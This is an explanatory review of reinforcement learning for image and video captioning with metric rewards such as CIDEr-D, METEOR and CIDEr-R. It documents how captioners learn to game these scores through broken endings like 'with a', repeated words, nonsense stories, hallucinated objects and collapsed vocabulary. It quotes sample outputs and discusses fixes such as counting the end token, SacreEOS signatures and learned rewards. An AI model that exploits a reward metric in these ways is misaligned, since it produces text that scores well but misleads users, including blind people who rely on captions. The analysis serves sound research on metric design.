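For large vision-language models, which take images and text as input and can write long, detailed descriptions, researchers now mostly use rewards other than CIDEr and similar metrics. *CapRL* (2025) identifies the difficulty of designing an objective reward as the main obstacle to reinforcement learning for captions. It scores a caption by whether a language model can answer questions about the image from the caption alone. *BalCapRL* (2026) balances several rewards. *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026) trains a Qwen3-VL model with GRPO, using a second language model to check each caption against a list of items it should mention.

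## What do models learn to write for the score alone?

Some of the points captioners gain from training on CIDEr come from words that describe nothing. In the supplement to their SCST paper, Rennie and colleagues report that during development, trivial fragments such as "with a" and "and a" dominated the gains until the researchers counted the end-of-sentence token as a word. This happened even though their reward was CIDEr-D, which includes the length penalty and clipping that Vedantam and colleagues had added to prevent gaming.

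### Captions that break off

Guo, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior*, counted these fragment endings. They trained two captioners on COCO with SCST, one with attention and one without, apparently leaving the end token out of the reward. After cross-entropy training, neither model produced any fragment endings. After SCST, 46.4 percent of the captions from the model without attention broke off in words such as "with a" or "on a", and 43.7 percent of those from the model with attention. Three of the broken captions, with their CIDEr scores, were:

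| Caption | CIDEr |
|---|---|
| a tall building with a clock tower with a | 160.1 |
| a man doing a trick on a skateboard on a | 146.5 |
| a person holding a cell phone in a | 132.4 |

All three score far above the models' averages, which were 101.8 and 105.7. Without its last two words, each would be an ordinary caption.

Guo and colleagues also deleted the broken endings and scored the captions again:

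| Captioner and metric | Cross-entropy | SCST | SCST, endings removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attention, CIDEr | 89.8 | 101.8 | 96.1 |
| Attention, CIDEr | 95.1 | 105.7 | 100.8 |
| No attention, METEOR | 24.2 | 24.6 | 23.9 |
| Attention, METEOR | 24.8 | 25.2 | 24.1 |

The endings account for 5.7 of the 12.0 CIDEr points that the first model gained and 4.9 of the second model's 10.6, nearly half in both cases. Without them, the captions score slightly lower on METEOR than those the models wrote before reinforcement learning. The captions also score higher on METEOR, BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L with the broken endings than without them, so checking the CIDEr gain against these other n-gram metrics would not have revealed the problem.

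Video captioners also learned to leave captions unfinished. In *Consensus-based Sequence Training for Video Captioning*, Phan, Henter and colleagues (2017) trained models on short clips with 20 reference captions each. The models wrote "a woman is talking to a", "a woman is talking about a" and "a girl is applying makeup to her". The researchers suspected that the right final word was hard to predict, while bigrams such as "to a" were so common in the references that they earned reward anyway. Counting the end token in the score substantially reduced the problem, whereas Rennie and colleagues say it completely solved the problem in their models.

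### Why a fragment pays

A small invented example shows how the score rewards a broken ending. It uses only the bigram part of CIDEr-D, with raw counts, and a dataset of 1,000 images. One image has two references, "a man riding a wave in the ocean" and "a surfer on a wave". The table shows how many images have each bigram in their references, and the rarity weight that results:

| Bigram | Images | Weight |
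|---|---|---|
| on a | 300 | 1.20 |
| in the | 250 | 1.39 |
| a man | 200 | 1.61 |
| riding a | 25 | 3.69 |
| a wave, man riding, the ocean | 20 | 3.91 |
| a surfer | 15 | 4.20 |
| wave in, man surfing, surfing a | 10 | 4.61 |
| surfer on | 8 | 4.83 |

Caption A, "a man surfing a wave", shares "a man" and "a wave" with the first reference, so the numerator of the similarity is 1.61² + 3.91² = 17.9. The caption's vector has length 7.77 and the reference's 9.23, which gives a similarity of 0.250. The caption is three words shorter than this reference, so the length penalty multiplies the similarity by 0.882, leaving 0.220. A shares only "a wave" with the second reference, which gives a similarity of 0.259. There is no length penalty because both have five words. The average of 0.220 and 0.259, multiplied by 10, is 2.40.

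Caption B is "a man surfing a wave in the". It also shares "wave in" and "in the" with the first reference, which raises the numerator to 41.0 and the similarity to 0.486. B is only one word shorter than that reference, so the length penalty barely reduces this similarity. Its match with the second reference drops to 0.209 after the penalty, but the total score is 3.44, 43 percent higher than A's.

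The common bigram "in the" adds only 1.9 to the numerator, while "wave in" adds 21.2. The reward comes mostly from the bigram that joins a content word to the fragment, which is rare in the dataset but likely in a caption about a wave. The length penalty also favours B, because the extra words bring it closer in length to the longer reference.

A model may stop at "the" instead of adding a noun because a wrong noun lowers the score. In the example, adding the right noun, "ocean", raises the score to 3.96, but adding "river" lowers it to 3.13 if "the river" is as common in the dataset as "the ocean". Stopping at "the" therefore gives the higher expected score unless the model is at least 37 percent sure of the noun.

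Counting the end token changes this, because every caption and reference then has one more bigram, made of its last word and END. Suppose "wave END", "ocean END" and "river END" each occur in the references for 15 images, which gives them a weight of 4.20. No reference ends in "the", so "the END" gets the highest possible weight, 6.91. Common scoring code gives this weight to any unseen n-gram, as does the code in RL4LMs, a software library for training language models with reinforcement learning. Since "the END" matches no bigram in either reference, it lowers B's similarity to both.

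| Caption | Score without END | Score with END |
|---|---|---|
| a man surfing a wave | 2.40 | 3.03 |
| a man surfing a wave in the | 3.44 | 2.47 |
| a man surfing a wave in the ocean | 3.96 | 4.10 |
| a man surfing a wave in the river | 3.13 | 2.60 |

The broken caption drops from second place to last. When the noun is uncertain, a model now does best by stopping after "wave", as a careful writer would. This result depends on the high weight of the unseen ending. If "the END" had zero weight, B would still beat A, by 3.10 to 3.03.

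Rennie and colleagues also note that training must credit the caption's reward to the model's choice of the end token. Otherwise the model is never rewarded for finishing, and its sentences run on. Ordinary training can instead make captions end too early. *The Devil is in the EOS* describes how models trained on short captions learn to choose the end token too soon when the task calls for a detailed description, and uses sequence training to reduce that bias.

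The end token forces the model to complete the phrase, but the result can still be poor. Rennie and colleagues print the five most probable captions from each of their systems for a picture of someone holding a tiny giraffe. After cross-entropy training, their attention models produced "a person is holding a small giraffe in their hand". After SCST with the end token, the list included "a person holding a giraffe in a hand", and a simpler system's most probable caption was "a person is holding a cat in a hand". Because "in a hand" ends with a noun, it avoids the penalty that the token puts on captions ending "in a".

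### The missing token in published systems

The remedy was known from the start, but it is a small detail of the code and easy to overlook. Hu, Cavicchioli and Capotondi (2023), in *A request for clarity over the End of Sequence token*, measured how much difference it makes. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, on COCO with four random seeds. For each seed they took one model after cross-entropy training and continued it in two ways, with the end token counted in the reward and with the token left out. The CIDEr-D scores on the 5,000 test images were:

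| Seed | Token counted | Token left out | Share of captions broken | Token left out, fragments removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128.4 | 131.2 | 48.3% | 127.8 |
| 2 | 129.0 | 130.9 | 49.3% | 127.4 |
| 3 | 129.0 | 131.0 | 50.3% | 127.5 |
| 4 | 129.1 | 130.7 | 50.4% | 126.8 |
| Average | 128.9 | 130.9 | 49.6% | 127.3 |

Training without the token raised the CIDEr-D score for every seed, by 2.0 points on average, but broke half the captions. With the fragments removed, the captions scored 1.6 points lower than those from models trained with the token, so the remaining text was also slightly worse by this metric. In an ensemble of the four models, 50.2 percent of captions were still broken.

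Nearly 90 percent of the fragments ended in "a". The rest mostly ended in "in", "of", "the", "with", "on" or "and". An ending in "on" can be grammatical, but the model also wrote phrases like "a beach with a surfboard on". The share of broken captions rose during training and levelled off at about half. Hu and colleagues found no simple rule for which captions would break. The surfing example suggests that a caption may break when no noun is probable enough to be worth the risk, but they didn't test this.

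The end token has to be included both when calculating the reward and earlier, when calculating the rarity weights. Hu and colleagues found that including it in only one of these calculations led to both lower scores and broken captions. They say the remedy works because the end token outweighs function words such as "a" and "the", but the token alone has a weight of zero because every reference contains it. The effect has to come from longer n-grams that contain the token, like "the END" in the example.

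They also retrained three published captioners without the token:

| System | Test score with token | Test score without | Gain on test images | Gain on validation images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AoANet (2019) | 127.6 | 131.0 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| X-Transformer (2020) | 131.8 | 133.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| ExpansionNet (2022, ensemble) | 143.7 | 145.3 | 1.6 | 2.7 |

AoANet and X-Transformer were the leading designs of successive years. With the token, they are 4.2 points apart on the test images. Leaving out the token would have raised AoANet's score by 3.4 points without any improvement to the model, so comparing a system that counts the token with one that doesn't can easily hide a year's progress or show progress that didn't happen.

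Such comparisons were common. Hu and colleagues surveyed 25 captioning systems published between 2018 and 2022. Twelve counted the end-of-sequence token, eight left it out, and five were unclear because their code was unavailable. Those eight all date from 2020 or later and include all three systems from 2021. The survey had to rely on reading code because half of a faulty system's captions are intact, so the few examples printed in a paper can hide the fault. Researchers who know about the issue must choose between lower scores and broken sentences, and newcomers may copy the faulty code because its scores are higher.

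Hu and colleagues' answer is disclosure. Their software package, SacreEOS, generates a short signature for authors to print alongside their scores. It is modelled on SacreBLEU, which does the same for BLEU scores in machine translation, where different ways of splitting text into words had made results hard to compare. One of the two most common signatures is:

`STANDARD_wInit+Cider-D[n4,s6.0]+average[nspi5]+1.0.0`

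"STANDARD" means that training counted the end token, and a different label replaces it otherwise. "wInit" refers to the initial calculation of rarity weights from a set of references. The next part is the reward, CIDEr-D with n-grams of up to four words and a length penalty with σ = 6. "average[nspi5]" means that the baseline was an average reward, with five sampled captions per image. The last part is the package version. Authors can get a signature by answering a few questions on the command line or by training with the package's own code, which generates it automatically.

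The package includes a small demonstration that trains the same captioner with and without the token. In the printed example, the captioner produces no broken captions with the token and 531 without it. Hu and colleagues considered it outside the scope of their work to declare one version correct, since established systems use both. The package also can't prevent a false signature if authors fill in the answers by hand.

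### Repeated words when references are long

On a dataset with long references, CIDEr-D's length penalty encouraged models to pad captions with repeated words, which it was meant to prevent. *CIDEr-R* (dos Santos, Colombini and Avila, 2021) uses #PraCegoVer, a collection of Instagram images with Portuguese descriptions written for people who cannot see the pictures. Each image has only one reference. The references average 37.8 words, compared with 10.5 on COCO, and vary far more in length.

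After training on this data with SCST and CIDEr-D, AoANet captioned one aerial photograph in Portuguese. In translation, the caption begins "aerial aerial aerial photo of the city of Florianópolis showing houses houses" and ends with "some houses and houses".

The length penalty depends only on how many words longer or shorter a caption is than its reference. Suppose the reference has 38 words and the model can write only 20 sensible ones. The 18-word gap cuts the caption's score to 1.1 percent of what it would be without the penalty. Adding any 18 words would remove the penalty and, if similarity to the reference stayed the same, multiply the score by 90. Even if the added words halved the similarity, the padded caption would still score 45 times as much as the short one.

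dos Santos and colleagues replaced this penalty with two others. The first makes the permitted gap proportional to the length of the reference:

$$P_L = \exp\left(-\frac{(l(c)-l(s))^2}{l(s)^2}\right)$$

With this formula, the 20-word caption keeps 80 percent of its score. The second penalty targets repetition. It multiplies together one factor for each different word $w$ in the caption and takes the root given by the caption's length:

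$$P_R = \prod_{w} f(w)^{1/l(c)}$$

If the word also occurs in the reference, $f(w)$ is $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the difference between its counts in the two texts. If it doesn't, $f(w)$ is 1 divided by its count in the caption, so the word is penalized only when it is repeated. CIDEr-R multiplies the clipped similarity by $P_R^{0.8} \cdot P_L^{0.2}$. A random search produced these exponents, which put most of the weight on avoiding repetition.

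Repetition also appeared on COCO when the references were fewer and longer. In one experiment, the researchers kept only the longest reference for each image and dropped images whose reference was of middling length, so the remaining references averaged 13.7 words. The reference for one test image was "A cat stares at itself in a mirror." The model trained on CIDEr-D wrote "a black and white cat sitting in a mirror looking in a mirror", while the one trained on CIDEr-R wrote "a cat sitting in front of a mirror". The CIDEr-D model padded its caption to 13 words although this reference has only eight, probably because it had learned to match the typical length of its training references.

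Under CIDEr-R's formula, "a", "in" and "mirror" each occur once too often in the caption with two mirrors, so each gets a factor of ½. The product is ⅛, and its thirteenth root is 0.85. Combining this with the length penalty of 0.68 gives a weighted result of 0.81. CIDEr-D's length penalty alone would have been 0.71, so CIDEr-R penalizes this caption less. Its main advantage in training is that a short caption no longer scores almost nothing compared with a padded one.

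CIDEr-R only partly corrects CIDEr-D's tendency to score nonsense above correct captions, as a set of invented captions shows. The reference describes a bird on a cow's back, with a dog and another bird nearby. CIDEr-D gives 201.1 to nonsense beginning "A bird sitting on the on on on cat and a dog", and only 54.7 to "A dog and a cow with a bird sitting on its back". CIDEr-R reverses that order, giving the nonsense 129.6 and the sentence 168.7, but it still scores the nonsense above three of the five correct descriptions tested. In 15 such comparisons, the correct caption scored higher 4 times under CIDEr-R and once under CIDEr-D.

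The results of training on CIDEr-R are mixed:

| Dataset | CIDEr-D after training on CIDEr-D | CIDEr-D after training on CIDEr-R | SPICE after training on CIDEr-D | SPICE after training on CIDEr-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, five references | 120.5 | 116.2 | 21.1 | 20.3 |
| COCO subset, one long reference | 97.9 | 93.5 | 22.7 | 23.5 |
| #PraCegoVer, up to 20 words | 9.5 | 10.9 | – | – |
| #PraCegoVer, all lengths | 4.7 | 3.3 | – | – |

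On ordinary COCO, training on CIDEr-R lowers scores on all other metrics. With one long reference, SPICE rises but METEOR and BLEU-4 fall. The rise in SPICE is weak evidence of better captions because repeated words barely affect it. On the Portuguese descriptions of up to 20 words, training on CIDEr-R gives a higher CIDEr-D score than training on CIDEr-D itself, which suggests that CIDEr-D's penalty was hindering learning. On the Portuguese descriptions of all lengths, scores are close to zero with either reward.

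The researchers did not ask people to compare captions from the two kinds of training, so their evidence that training with CIDEr-R produces better captions is a set of printed examples. They did test the metric against human choices in PASCAL-50S, the dataset Vedantam and colleagues had used. With a single reference caption, CIDEr-R's rate of agreement with people on pairs of machine captions was 1.2 percentage points higher than CIDEr-D's.

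### Stories without content

The most complete breakdown came from visual storytelling, a task in which a model writes a short story about a series of five photographs. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *No Metrics Are Perfect*, used a dataset of about 50,000 such stories, with five references for each series. They trained a model with cross-entropy and then continued it with each of four metrics as the reward:

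| Reward | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (cross-entropy) | 62.3 | 13.7 | 34.8 | 29.7 | 8.7 |
| METEOR | 68.1 | 6.8 | **40.2** | 30.0 | 1.2 |
| ROUGE-L | 58.1 | 0 | 27.0 | **33.8** | 0 |
| BLEU | 62.1 | 13.9 | 34.6 | 29.0 | 8.9 |
| CIDEr | 61.9 | 13.8 | 34.9 | 29.7 | 8.1 |

Training on METEOR raised the METEOR score by 5.4 points, but the stories became nonsense. One begins "We had a great time to have a lot of the" and later includes "They were to be a of the" and "The and it were to be the". The model trained on ROUGE-L wrote "we the was a . and to the ." five times in a row.

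After training on METEOR, the model's BLEU-1 score, which counts only single words, went up, while its BLEU-4 score fell by half. This indicates that the model had learned to use words that almost any story contains, such as "the", "to" and "of". METEOR's penalty for scattered matches was evidently too small to outweigh the gain from additional matches. Training on METEOR lowered CIDEr by 86 percent here, compared with 11 percent in Rennie and colleagues' captioning experiment. Stories about the same photographs differ much more than captions do, which makes function words a safer choice relative to content words.

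Training on BLEU or CIDEr failed in a different way, as it hardly changed the model. Training on CIDEr even lowered CIDEr slightly. Wang and colleagues found that many sensible stories scored close to zero on both metrics because they shared few long phrases with any reference. One story with a BLEU-3 score of zero begins "I had a great time at the restaurant today. The food was delicious." If most attempts score about the same, the scores give reinforcement learning little information for separating good attempts from bad ones.

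Wang and colleagues proposed AREL (Adversarial Reward Learning), which replaces the metric with a reward learned from human stories. One network, the storyteller, writes a sentence for each photograph. A second, the reward network, computes a reward from the sentence's runs of two, three and four words, combined with features of the photograph. It is trained to give higher rewards to human stories than to the storyteller's. Training alternates between the two networks, so if the storyteller starts using a formula that earns a high reward without resembling human writing, the reward network can learn to give it a lower reward, which a fixed metric can't do.

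The storyteller learns by REINFORCE, with the update

$$\big(R(W) - \log \pi(W) - b\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(W)$$

where $R(W)$ is the learned reward for story $W$, $\pi(W)$ is the probability that the storyteller gives it, and $b$ is a baseline. The term $-\log \pi(W)$ is larger for improbable stories and so discourages the model from putting all its probability on one high-scoring text. In theory, the best storyteller writes each story with a probability proportional to $e^{R(W)}$ and doesn't simply repeat the story with the highest reward. Wang and colleagues also had to keep the reward within fixed bounds, because training became unstable without them.

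AREL barely moved the metrics. METEOR rose from 34.8 to 35.0 and CIDEr from 8.7 to 9.4 in the version they used for comparison. People saw a much larger difference. Wang and colleagues had workers on Mechanical Turk judge 150 stories from each system, with five workers per story. In one test, each worker saw a machine's story beside a human one and had to say which was human:

| Training | Machine's story chosen as the human one |
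|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 22.4% |
| BLEU reward | 23.4% |
| CIDEr reward | 13.8% |
| Standard adversarial training | 34.3% |
| AREL | 38.4% |

In a second test, workers compared AREL's stories with those of the other systems. They found AREL's more relevant to the photographs than the cross-entropy model's in 61.7 percent of cases and less relevant in 25.1 percent. They rated AREL's higher for expressiveness, which included grammar, coherence and lack of repetition, in 66.1 percent of cases and the cross-entropy model's higher in 18.8 percent.

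The two tests give different results for the CIDEr reward. The CIDEr-trained model did much worse than the cross-entropy model in the first test, but slightly better than it against AREL in the second, where it lost on relevance by 56.1 to 28.2. The evidence that AREL improved the stories is therefore stronger than the evidence that CIDEr made them worse. Wang and colleagues did not show workers stories from the models trained on METEOR or ROUGE-L, so the evidence against those two rewards consists of the sample texts and the collapse of the other metrics.

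## Do the captions become less accurate or less varied?

Anyone who reads a page of output will notice broken endings and repeated words. It is easier to miss a smooth sentence that names something that isn't in the picture, because the reader has to check it against the photograph. A caption can also be so general that it would fit hundreds of other pictures, which readers are likely to notice only if they see the captions of many other photographs.

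### Objects that are not in the picture

To count hallucinated objects, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, proposed a measure called CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). One version works per sentence and the other per object:

$$\text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}$$

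CHAIR covers the 80 types of object that COCO's annotators outlined in the photographs. A program finds these objects in each caption with a list of synonyms, so that "player" counts as a person. An object counts as hallucinated if it appears neither among the outlines nor in any reference caption. Both sources are necessary because the annotators outlined only dining tables, though people also write "table" for a coffee table, and because the reference captions leave out much of what a scene contains. CHAIR doesn't detect a wrong colour, number or action, or any hallucinated object outside the 80 types.

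For a picture of a woman on the phone, a captioner called Neural Baby Talk wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench". There is no bench, so one of the three objects in the caption is false, which gives a per-object CHAIR score of 0.33. Another captioner, TopDown, correctly wrote "A woman is talking on a cell phone". The false caption scored 87 on CIDEr and the correct one 54. The false caption also scored higher on SPICE, by 22 to 13, and only METEOR favored the correct one, by 26 to 23. Neural Baby Talk was trained only with cross-entropy, so this example shows that CIDEr can favor a false caption, but not what a model learns from training on CIDEr.

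For the effect of training, Rohrbach and colleagues compared five captioners before and after SCST on CIDEr, using the 5,000 COCO test images:

| Captioner | CIDEr before | CIDEr after | Captions with a hallucinated object, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 | 93.0 | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| FC | 95.8 | 103.9 | 15.4% | 14.4% |
| Att2In | 102.0 | 106.7 | 10.8% | 12.2% |
| TopDown | 107.6 | 117.2 | 8.4% | 13.6% |
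| TopDown-BB | 113.7 | 120.6 | 8.3% | 10.4% |

LRCN and FC work from a summary of the whole image, while the other three models can attend to parts of it. TopDown-BB attends to regions proposed by an object detector. After SCST, all three attention models hallucinated more, LRCN stayed the same and FC improved slightly. TopDown changed the most, from about 420 false captions to about 680, although its SPICE and METEOR scores rose along with CIDEr. Its hallucination rate was 7 points lower than FC's before SCST but less than 1 point lower afterwards, so training on CIDEr removed most of the better design's advantage in accuracy.

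These figures come from beam search with a width of five, which reduced hallucination in every cross-entropy model but sometimes increased it after SCST. With greedy decoding, Att2In's rate after SCST was 10.8 percent, no higher than the cross-entropy model's rate with beam search. Its apparent rise may therefore come from beam search rather than SCST.

In *Let there be a clock on the beach*, Biten, Gomez and Karatzas (2021) repeated the comparison without beam search, using AoANet and UpDown, which has the same design as TopDown-BB. They also trained a version of each model that takes a list of the objects in the image as extra input.

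| Captioner | CIDEr before | CIDEr after | False captions before | After | False objects before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDown | 108.4 | 121.5 | 10.1% | 11.9% | 6.9% | 7.7% |
| AoANet | 111.0 | 127.2 | 9.1% | 9.6% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| UpDown with object list | 112.7 | 124.7 | 6.4% | 5.9% | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| AoANet with object list | 110.0 | 119.6 | 7.1% | 7.8% | 4.4% | 4.8% |

Biten and colleagues conclude that self-critical training makes models hallucinate more. Their results support this for plain UpDown, but the change in plain AoANet was only 25 captions out of 5,000 and could be chance. UpDown with the object list became more accurate. Across both studies, hallucination often rose with CIDEr training and rarely fell by much, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the captioner. CIDEr rose by 2 to 16 points in these comparisons, but none showed a comparable gain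 in accuracy about objects.

Adversarial training had the opposite effect in one case. Rohrbach and colleagues tested a captioner trained against a second network, which was itself trained to distinguish the captioner's output from human captions. The share of false captions was 8.2 percent, compared with 10.7 percent for the same captioner after cross-entropy training, while CIDEr was 79.3 compared with 100.4. Mentioning an object that isn't in the picture probably helps the second network recognise a machine's caption.

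### Why a likely object pays

Hallucinated objects are usually plausible. Nearly all the models hallucinated dining tables most often, often after the words "sitting" or "on top of". Models also mentioned laptops with cats, and sinks in kitchens, when the images didn't show them. In Biten and colleagues' example of a man on a beach, UpDown's caption added a surfboard and AoANet's added a frisbee.

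To find out where such errors come from, Rohrbach and colleagues trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. One captioner had wrongly added "and a fork" when describing a plate of broccoli. The image model's top predictions were bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, but the word model's top prediction was "fork". The researchers then gradually removed parts of TopDown. As the captioner lost access to the details of the image, its errors became more frequent and more like the word model's. This shows that the captioner relied more on common word patterns when it had less visual information. It is only indirect evidence about CIDEr training, because the experiment compared model designs rather than training methods.

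Their hypothesis about SCST is that CIDEr doesn't penalise hallucination enough. Across individual captions, the correlation between CIDEr and the absence of hallucinated objects was 0.26 for FC, 0.23 for Att2In and 0.19 for TopDown, the best of the three captioners. The correlations for SPICE were slightly higher, at 0.32, 0.28 and 0.22. The researchers also blocked TopDown from using words for absent objects. For one photograph with no cat in it, this changed the caption from "A cat is sitting on a bed in a room" to "A bed with a blanket and a pillow on it". The new caption no longer mentioned a cat, but its CIDEr score was 52.5, down from 69.7.

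The invented surfing example from the previous section shows how small the penalty can be. With the end token counted, the caption scored 3.03 if it stopped after "wave", 4.10 if it continued with the right place, "in the ocean", and 2.60 with a wrong one, "in the river". A right guess gains 1.07 and a wrong guess loses 0.43, so naming a place pays whenever the chance of being right is above 0.43/1.50, or 29 percent. A careful person would want to be much surer than that. The wrong guess costs little because "wave in" and "in the" still match the reference. (If no reference mentioned a place at all, the loss would be larger.)

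CIDEr also compares the caption only with the reference captions, not with the image. Mentioning a visible object that none of the references mention lowers the score as much as mentioning an equally rare object that isn't there. Training on CIDEr therefore favours what people usually mention in such a scene, and information from the image helps the model only to the extent that it predicts their words.

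### The same caption again and again

The same preference for likely words reduces variety. Wang and Chan (2019), in *Describing like humans*, had captioners write ten captions for each of the 5,000 test images and measured how much the ten differed. Their measure, Self-CIDEr, starts from a table of the CIDEr similarity between every pair of the $m$ captions and computes the table's eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \geq \lambda_2 \geq \dots$, which indicate how many separate themes the captions contain:

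$$\text{Self-CIDEr} = -\log_m \frac{\sqrt{\lambda_1}}{\sum_{i}\sqrt{\lambda_i}}$$

A set of ten identical captions has a single nonzero eigenvalue and scores 0. Ten captions with no weighted n-gram in common have ten equal eigenvalues and score 1. Two unrelated captions, each repeated five times, score 0.30. The measure correlated with workers' ratings of how varied a set was at 0.62.

Measured by Self-CIDEr, captions from CIDEr-trained models were far less varied than people's captions or those from the same models after cross-entropy training. People's captions for a picture of a rainy street scored 0.97 and mentioned a man peeking out of a doorway as well as the people under umbrellas. Att2In, trained on CIDEr, wrote "a group of people walking in the rain with umbrellas" all ten times, which gave it a Self-CIDEr of 0 and a CIDEr score of 148.

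Shi, Li and Wang (2021), in *Partial Off-policy Learning*, found the same pattern in five captioners trained on CIDEr. Three of them are shown here, along with the researchers' own method and human captions. Each CIDEr score is an average over all the captions sampled for an image.

| Source of captions | CIDEr | Distinct captions per image | Self-CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaAtt | 109.9 | 11.5% | 0.12 |
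| UpDown | 111.9 | 16.3% | 0.16 |
| AoANet | 123.0 | 17.8% | 0.17 |
| Shi and colleagues' method | 89.9 | 92.0% | 0.69 |
| People | 84.5 | 100% | 0.89 |

A caption that a model repeats can still be wrong. For one photograph, their CIDEr-trained baseline wrote five times that a dog was standing next to a bicycle. Four of the five human captions mention a bag or backpack, and none mentions a bicycle.

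The training objective favors collapse onto one caption, because the expected reward is highest when all the probability goes to the highest-scoring caption. Suppose two good captions for an image score 1.2 and 1.1. A model that writes each half the time earns 1.15 on average, while one that always writes the first earns 1.2, even if people use both equally often. Cross-entropy discourages this collapse because its loss grows without limit as the probability of any reference caption approaches zero.

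Sampling reinforces this because, as Shi and colleagues describe, the model samples a rewarded caption more often, which strengthens it again. Once nearly every sample is identical to the greedy caption, the difference in their rewards is almost always zero, so SCST provides almost no training signal.

CIDEr's averaging adds a further pull towards the typical. If $e(c)$ is the caption's n-gram vector scaled to length 1, the average similarity to the $m$ references equals the similarity to a single average vector:

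$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} e(c)\cdot e(s_j) = e(c)\cdot\bar{e}$$

Averaging thus turns five people's descriptions into one target, which may not match any of them. Shi and colleagues replaced the average with the similarity to the closest reference. This change alone raised UpDown's Self-CIDEr only from 0.16 to 0.21. Drawing some training captions from the more varied cross-entropy model raised it to 0.31, and doing both raised it to 0.69. Averaging therefore explains only part of the lack of variety, since a reward that scores many different captions highly helps little if the model keeps sampling the same one.

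### Trading variety for score

Wang and Chan also trained captioners on a mixture of the two objectives, cross-entropy plus the CIDEr reward multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ increased, average CIDEr rose and diversity fell. Their supplement gives scores for ten captions of one photograph, a woman playing a video game:

| Training | Average CIDEr | Self-CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 71.8 | 0.91 |
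| Mixture, λ = 5 | 94.4 | 0.81 |
| Mixture, λ = 10 | 120.6 | 0.51 |
| Mixture, λ = 20 | 148.4 | 0.31 |
| CIDEr only | 129.6 | 0.27 |

People's captions of this photograph had a Self-CIDEr of 0.85. The cross-entropy model scored higher, partly because it wrote nonsense such as "a beautiful about a pose while holding a video game". The CIDEr-only model wrote only three different sentences, all grammatical. Wang and Chan recommend $\lambda = 5$ as closest to human captions overall, but with that weight the model still wrote "a girl playing a wii for her wii". They judge models on diversity and accuracy together because high diversity is worth little when it comes from errors.

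The mixture may be unnecessary. Luo and Shakhnarovich (2020), in *Analysis of diversity-accuracy tradeoff in image captioning*, instead changed the sampling temperature $T$, which divides the logits before the program turns them into probabilities. A temperature below 1 makes probable words even more probable. With $T = 0.5$, an ordinary cross-entropy model wrote sets of five captions with an average CIDEr of 94.1 and a Self-CIDEr of 0.72. Both scores are slightly better than those from Shi and colleagues' special training, although the captioners differ and Self-CIDEr depends on how many captions a set contains.

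Raising the temperature of a CIDEr-trained model made its captions more varied, but in every setting that Luo and Shakhnarovich tried, it had a worse combination of accuracy and diversity than the cross-entropy model. They suspect that CIDEr training ranks the less probable words poorly, so a higher temperature mostly brings in bad ones. When each model produced only one caption per image, the CIDEr-trained model still scored higher on CIDEr and SPICE.

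### A smaller vocabulary

Most people who use a captioner see only one caption per image, so repetition among ten samples may not bother them. Repetition across images is more serious. Honda, Watanabe and Matsumoto (2022), in *Switching to Discriminative Image Captioning by Relieving a Bottleneck of Reinforcement Learning*, show four different photographs for which a CIDEr-trained transformer generated the same caption. Words such as "tied" and "docked", which would have helped distinguish the photographs, appeared in none of its test captions.

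The researchers counted the different words in each model's captions for the 5,000 test images. They also gave each caption to a retrieval model, which searched all 5,000 images for the one the caption was written for. The last two columns show how often the retrieval model ranked the right image first.

| Captioner | Words, cross-entropy | Words, SCST | CIDEr, cross-entropy | CIDEr, SCST | Found, cross-entropy | Found, SCST |
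|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Att2In | 689 | 445 | 110.7 | 117.4 | 19.0% | 16.3% |
| UpDown | 878 | 577 | 109.2 | 122.7 | 21.8% | 21.1% |
| Transformer | 935 | 753 | 112.2 | 127.7 | 26.5% | 26.6% |

All the models had 9,487 words available but left most of them unused after cross-entropy training. SCST then cut the number of words they used by another 19 to 35 percent. It affected retrieval much less, and only Att2In's captions became clearly harder to match to their images. By this measure, the transformer's captions became neither less nor more specific on average, despite its smaller vocabulary and a gain of 15.5 CIDEr points.

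Honda and colleagues attribute the loss of words to how SCST samples. A model trained with cross-entropy already gives most of its probability to frequent words. SCST can reward only the words that the model samples, so it hardly ever rewards rare ones. After SCST, the five most probable words typically held 99 percent of the probability at each step.

Rare words are also risky under CIDEr because they often match no reference. After cross-entropy training, the transformer's captions contained 10,661 words that were missing from the references, and this fell to 7,824 after SCST. Human captions contained 17,963, though the researchers compared those with one reference fewer. By this count, SCST made the captions less like human writing while raising their similarity score.

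Much of the vocabulary was easy to recover. Honda and colleagues retrained only the last layer of the finished transformer on the reference captions, giving more weight to words to which the model assigned low probability. One pass through the data, which took about ten minutes, raised the number of different words from 753 to 1,776 and the retrieval rate from 26.6 to 32.5 percent. CIDEr fell from 127.7 to 103.1, but human ratings showed no visible loss of quality, at least in a small sample of 50 images. Workers who compared the captions found the new ones more specific, at 3.34 on a scale where 3 meant no difference. They rated correctness at 4.45 out of 5, compared with 4.42 before, and fluency at 4.84, compared with 4.83. Other researchers have built the same aim into the reward, for instance by rewarding captions that let a program find the image.

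### Who is affected

Sighted people can see that there is no bench, but they still care about such errors. When Rohrbach and colleagues had workers rate captions of 500 images, combining CIDEr with CHAIR, which measures these errors, raised the correlation with the ratings from 0.28 to 0.32. For blind people, the caption may be the only information about the picture.

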